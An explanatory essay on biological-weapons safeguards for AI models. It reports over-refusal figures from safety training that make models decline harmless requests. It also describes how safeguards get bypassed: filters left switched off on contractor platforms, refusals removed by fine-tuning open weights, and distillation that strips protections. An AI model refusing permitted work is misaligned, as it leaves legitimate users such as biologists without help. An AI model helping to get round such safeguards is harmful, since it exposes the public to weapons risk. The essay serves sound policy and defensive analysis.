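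Google's alert thresholds and Tracked level are similar, but neither follows particular obstacles as the essay proposes. Anthropic has acknowledged that models may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity" around a threshold. Since Mythos 5, it has applied extra safeguards in that zone while judging that its models have not crossed the upper threshold. Writing this practice down as a commitment, with the results that would trigger it, would leave the company somewhat less free to change its mind and let others tell whether it had.

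## What limits access to a model judged dangerous?

A developer that treats a model as able to help novices with a known weapon needs safeguards that keep that help from people who would misuse it. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can put several layers of protection between a user and a dangerous answer.

| Layer | What it is for | Main cost |
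|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines dangerous requests | It also declines some harmless ones |
| Classifiers | Separate software screens conversations and blocks dangerous content | Biologists lose answers or get them from a weaker model |
| Monitoring and bans | Staff and software look for misuse across many conversations and close accounts | The company has to keep and examine users' conversations |
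| Vetted access | Known researchers get fewer restrictions | Applicants have to prove who they are and wait for approval |
| Security for model weights | Nobody can copy the model and run it without the other layers | Staff work under tighter controls |

A classifier is a program trained to sort text into categories, such as ordinary biology and weapons-related biology. Some of the classifiers Anthropic introduced in 2025 block content during a conversation, and more powerful ones look afterwards for attempts to get around the safeguards. The company worries most about any single technique that would get a model to give detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Such a technique would reveal far more than a single failure of the safeguards, which gives away one answer.

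Training a model to refuse more often usually makes it less helpful to honest users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, gives figures for this trade-off. One stage of safety training improved the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% but reduced its willingness to answer harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage reversed about half of the improvement and most of the reduction. With the same training data, a larger model wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often as a smaller one, while its score on harmful requests was only 3.1% lower.

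### What the filters cost biologists

Even an accurate filter will mostly stop honest people, because so few users are malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have a million conversations about biology and 20 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 19 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 500 flagged conversations is malicious, so a company that banned everyone it flagged would lose thousands of legitimate customers.

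This is a good reason to ban users only after someone has investigated, and to respond mildly to a flag, for instance by passing the question to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. The filters still hinder researchers in fields such as virology and toxicology the most, even though Anthropic loosened them in August 2026, because these researchers' legitimate questions look most like dangerous ones. Many of these researchers work on the vaccines and treatments that would be needed in an attack.

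Vetted access is meant to let these researchers use what the filters block. It works best for people at well-known institutions, who can easily prove what they do. An independent scientist, or one at a small university in a poor country, may have an equally good reason for access but find it much harder to prove. Vetting also requires some record of what users do with the model, and scientists may not want a company to keep details of their unpublished work.

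### Eleven months without filters

The most informative evidence on whether the layers hold comes from a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Its classifiers that block dangerous biological content had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the problem lasted from May 2025, when the company first released a model with these protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, but often not strictly enough by Anthropic's own account.

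A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the records reviewers would have needed to notice the problem. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the model's safety. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

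Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. That is probably right, but it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. Reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag would not reveal much. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing, harmful exchanges could still make up as many as one in 1,000, or 133,000 in all. A better check is to plant known examples of misuse and count how many Sonnet 5 finds.

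In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a smaller incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The fast response is reassuring, but the company's own monitoring had not flagged the incident.

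Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think there was a good chance that they had found a place where the classifiers were not running. Tests of how well a filter recognises dangerous content would not detect that kind of failure, so a company also has to check that the filter covers all the traffic it should.

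### Outside testers, bans and stolen weights

Government specialists test the filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute continuing access to its systems to look for weaknesses. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that the UK institute is much better at finding new weaknesses than Anthropic's other methods. This is a strong argument for outside testing. It also means that if the company's own staff find no weaknesses for a while, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

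Bans are common. Anthropic (2026) reported closing 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many involved weapons. A ban also may not last. In one of the biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the people running a banned service returned within days. Bans therefore work better for interrupting misuse and learning about it than for keeping people out permanently.

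Securing a model's weights matters more as models improve, because a thief could use the model without the company's filters, monitoring or vetting. Anthropic's current security standard is not designed to stop the most capable state hackers. Mowshowitz considers this unacceptable now that the company has an internal model ("Model 2" in the August report) somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by April 2026 the company had chosen and begun two "moonshot" research projects aimed at much stronger security. This is an early step, and the company keeps some details private to avoid helping attackers.

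### Five cases of worrying research

As far as Anthropic knows, its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is the first in which an AI company has published evidence of possible misuse of its models for biological weapons. All five cases involved working scientists. Two concerned research that could make dangerous viruses more harmful, and three concerned work that could lead to medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it was not asserting that any of the scientists intended harm.

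Anthropic became suspicious because one project was to take place at a military research institute, some users hid who they were, and one asked Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein of Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The hidden identities are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Anthropic does not offer its models in the regions where these people worked. Even a scientist with peaceful aims would have had to conceal their location to use Claude.

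The scientists may not have known the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A filter cannot work out the purpose of a question from its wording if the person asking does not know it. The subject of a question also reveals little about its purpose. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, for example, and doctors now use it to treat migraine.

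Readers of Anthropic's report have drawn firmer conclusions than the company did. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed it before publication, told The New York Times that it provided real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were trying to use advanced AI covertly. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), advises against dismissing the findings or overreacting to them, but writes that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. Anthropic's report supports that claim for AI in general, since it also describes people using Claude to write software for rockets and armed drones. The biological cases show concealed research with dangerous potential, but they don't establish its purpose.

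The cases are even weaker evidence about uplift. In one of the virus cases, filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which the company judged had mainly given clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. In another case, a user drafted an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. This saved a lot of time, but nobody knows how good the application would have been without the model, or whether it led to any laboratory work. All the users were already scientists, so the cases are no evidence about novices, and none of the five involved Anthropic's most capable models.

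The cases also don't show how common such research is, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable examples. The company got a better idea from a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

The filters kept knowledge of known weapons from novices, as Anthropic had designed them to do. Much of the research in the five cases was of a different kind, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also have stopped the development of new medicines. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions and some retention of data. The argument about filters is convincing, but the cases also suggest that vetting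 users will be hard. At least one of the researchers worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, so whoever decides on access will have to judge what an institution does as well as whether it is real.

### When anyone can download the model

Safeguards that depend on the developer hosting the model do not apply to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The developer cannot see how people use it, close their accounts or withdraw it. The model's refusals remain, but users can remove them with further training. But open weights also let researchers examine the model and test it for weaknesses, let organisations run it without sending their data to anyone, and prevent any single company from controlling who benefits.

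Restricting one company's closed model protects people partly by delaying wide access to its abilities, and that delay may be less than a year. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and the gap was still a matter of months in late 2026. The gap can be very small on written biology tests. The best open model in Reflection's comparison scored 56.4% on the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a version that also includes images, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Closed models may have a larger lead on long, difficult projects.

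Closed models may contribute to some of the catching up through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted unauthorised distillation of its models by seven Chinese laboratories. Its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous capabilities in biology even if the copied conversations contain little about the subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. If Anthropic is right, a developer can use a hosted model to create an unprotected one without anybody stealing the hosted model's weights.

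### Testing an open model at its worst

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it had to consider how other people might modify them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and computer security. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its High capability level. It might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

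This is a much better test for an open model than measuring how often the released version refuses. Its main limitation is that it reflects one team's skill and methods in 2025, while the weights will still be available years later to people with better methods. A developer that releases weights should therefore want a wider margin of safety than one that can later restrict access.

### Beam and marginal risk

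Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. It judged Beam by marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what already exists. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which under its framework means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the threat, relative to comparable open-weight models. It compared Beam with 12 such models.

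| Written test | Human expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | Joint 3rd |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% | 1st |

Beam's scores are well above the expert references but within or close to the range of the other models. On the pathogen test, where Beam came first, the top five models were within one percentage point of each other. Beam was also more cautious than most, refusing 64.6% of high-risk biological requests in one set of tests while answering 97.2% of the harmless ones. Ten of the other models refused fewer than 36% of the high-risk requests. Refusals did little to lower Beam's measured ability. It refused about 5% of the questions on the test of advanced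 problems, and excluding them raises its score by only two points.

Reflection also ran a small trial with people who had no scientific or technical education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and each had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological project. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi. However, one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

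Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish that, because it had no comparison group working without a model. It suggests that most novices score zero after five hours, but the estimate is imprecise. If one of ten participants scores above zero, the 95% interval for the true share runs from less than 1% to about 45%. The company treats the trial as only one piece of evidence and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

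The main argument for releasing Beam is that anyone who wanted an open-weight model to help with a biological weapon could already download one about as good. Withholding Beam would therefore have protected very few people while depriving everyone else of its benefits. If the other models are comparable, this is a strong argument in Beam's case.

### How small steps add up

The argument is much weaker as a rule for the whole industry, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. One of the 12 models that Reflection used for comparison was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier after making a similar comparison. The next developer will presumably include Beam in its own comparison.

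In Reflection's pathogen test, all 13 models beat the expert reference of 31%. A single release that raised the best open score from 31% to 61% would have looked like a major change, but the same rise spread over many releases may never count as a material change.

Measuring every model against a baseline from a fixed date, as OpenAI does for its High level, would show the accumulated change. Mowshowitz notes with approval that Anthropic's August report covers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers exist. But such measurements would give any one developer little reason to hold back, since its rivals' models would still be available.

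A limit that applies to everyone would have to come from a government or an agreement among developers. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, possibly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that the most powerful models built in the country are reviewed for serious national security risks. A national review would not settle what to do about models released abroad, which include most of those in Reflection's comparison.

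### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also try to make an open model safer by never training it on the most dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training models from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without measurably harming their other abilities. It also protected against later attempts to teach the models the missing material, more than ten times better than earlier methods did.

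That result is promising because the protection is part of the weights, so every copy has it. But the models had about 7 billion parameters and Beam has about 500 billion, so the method may not work as well at that size. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards. Reflection filtered personal information and sexual content out of Beam's training data, and says its future filtering will target individual harms.

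Filtering training data also disadvantages biologists. The developer of a hosted model can give vetted virologists answers withheld from the public, but only if the model learned the material in training. Developers could train a separate model for approved users, at considerable expense.

Researchers from several universities, cited by Bettelheim and Owens, warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that recommends protecting the most sensitive biological design tools and datasets. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, is more worried about open tools and data than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access. Guerra proposes tiered access that would keep most biological data open and make the datasets most prone to misuse available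 only to legitimate scientists. Restrictions could slow research, so the benefit depends on keeping the restricted tier small.

### Barriers outside AI

RAND's nine measures extend well beyond AI companies. They are meant to manage access to dangerous information, keep weapons materials from attackers, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from attempting an attack. Several would work whichever model an attacker used, including an open one that nobody can withdraw.

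Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA made to order, and suppliers can check whether an order matches something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening happens when somebody tries to turn information into a physical object, so the supplier doesn't need to know where the information came from. It also affects far fewer people than a chatbot filter, because most people who ask about biology never order DNA.

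Disease surveillance and vaccines limit the harm if an attack happens anyway. Surveillance, such as testing hospital patients and waste water, lets health services respond while an outbreak is small. Vaccines, treatments and cleaner indoor air then reduce the number of people each case infects. If each case would otherwise infect two people, preventing more than half of those infections would make the outbreak shrink. These measures also work against natural diseases, so they are worth paying for even if AI adds little to the danger.

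RAND's report treats this preparation as a form of deterrence. Even an attacker who does not fear punishment has less reason to spend months trying to start an outbreak if health services are likely to contain it quickly.

Guerra told Owens that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". Layering helps partly because an attempt must get past every safeguard. If two safeguards each fail to stop 10% of attempts, and the failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if there is also a 2% chance that a single fault disables both at once, the share that gets through rises to about 3% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01).

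On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting turned off both the filters and the records that would have exposed the problem. Adding another filter controlled by the same setting would not have helped. Safeguards run by different organisations are less likely to fail together, because a mistake in an AI company's software does not stop a DNA supplier from checking an order or a hospital from noticing an unusual illness.
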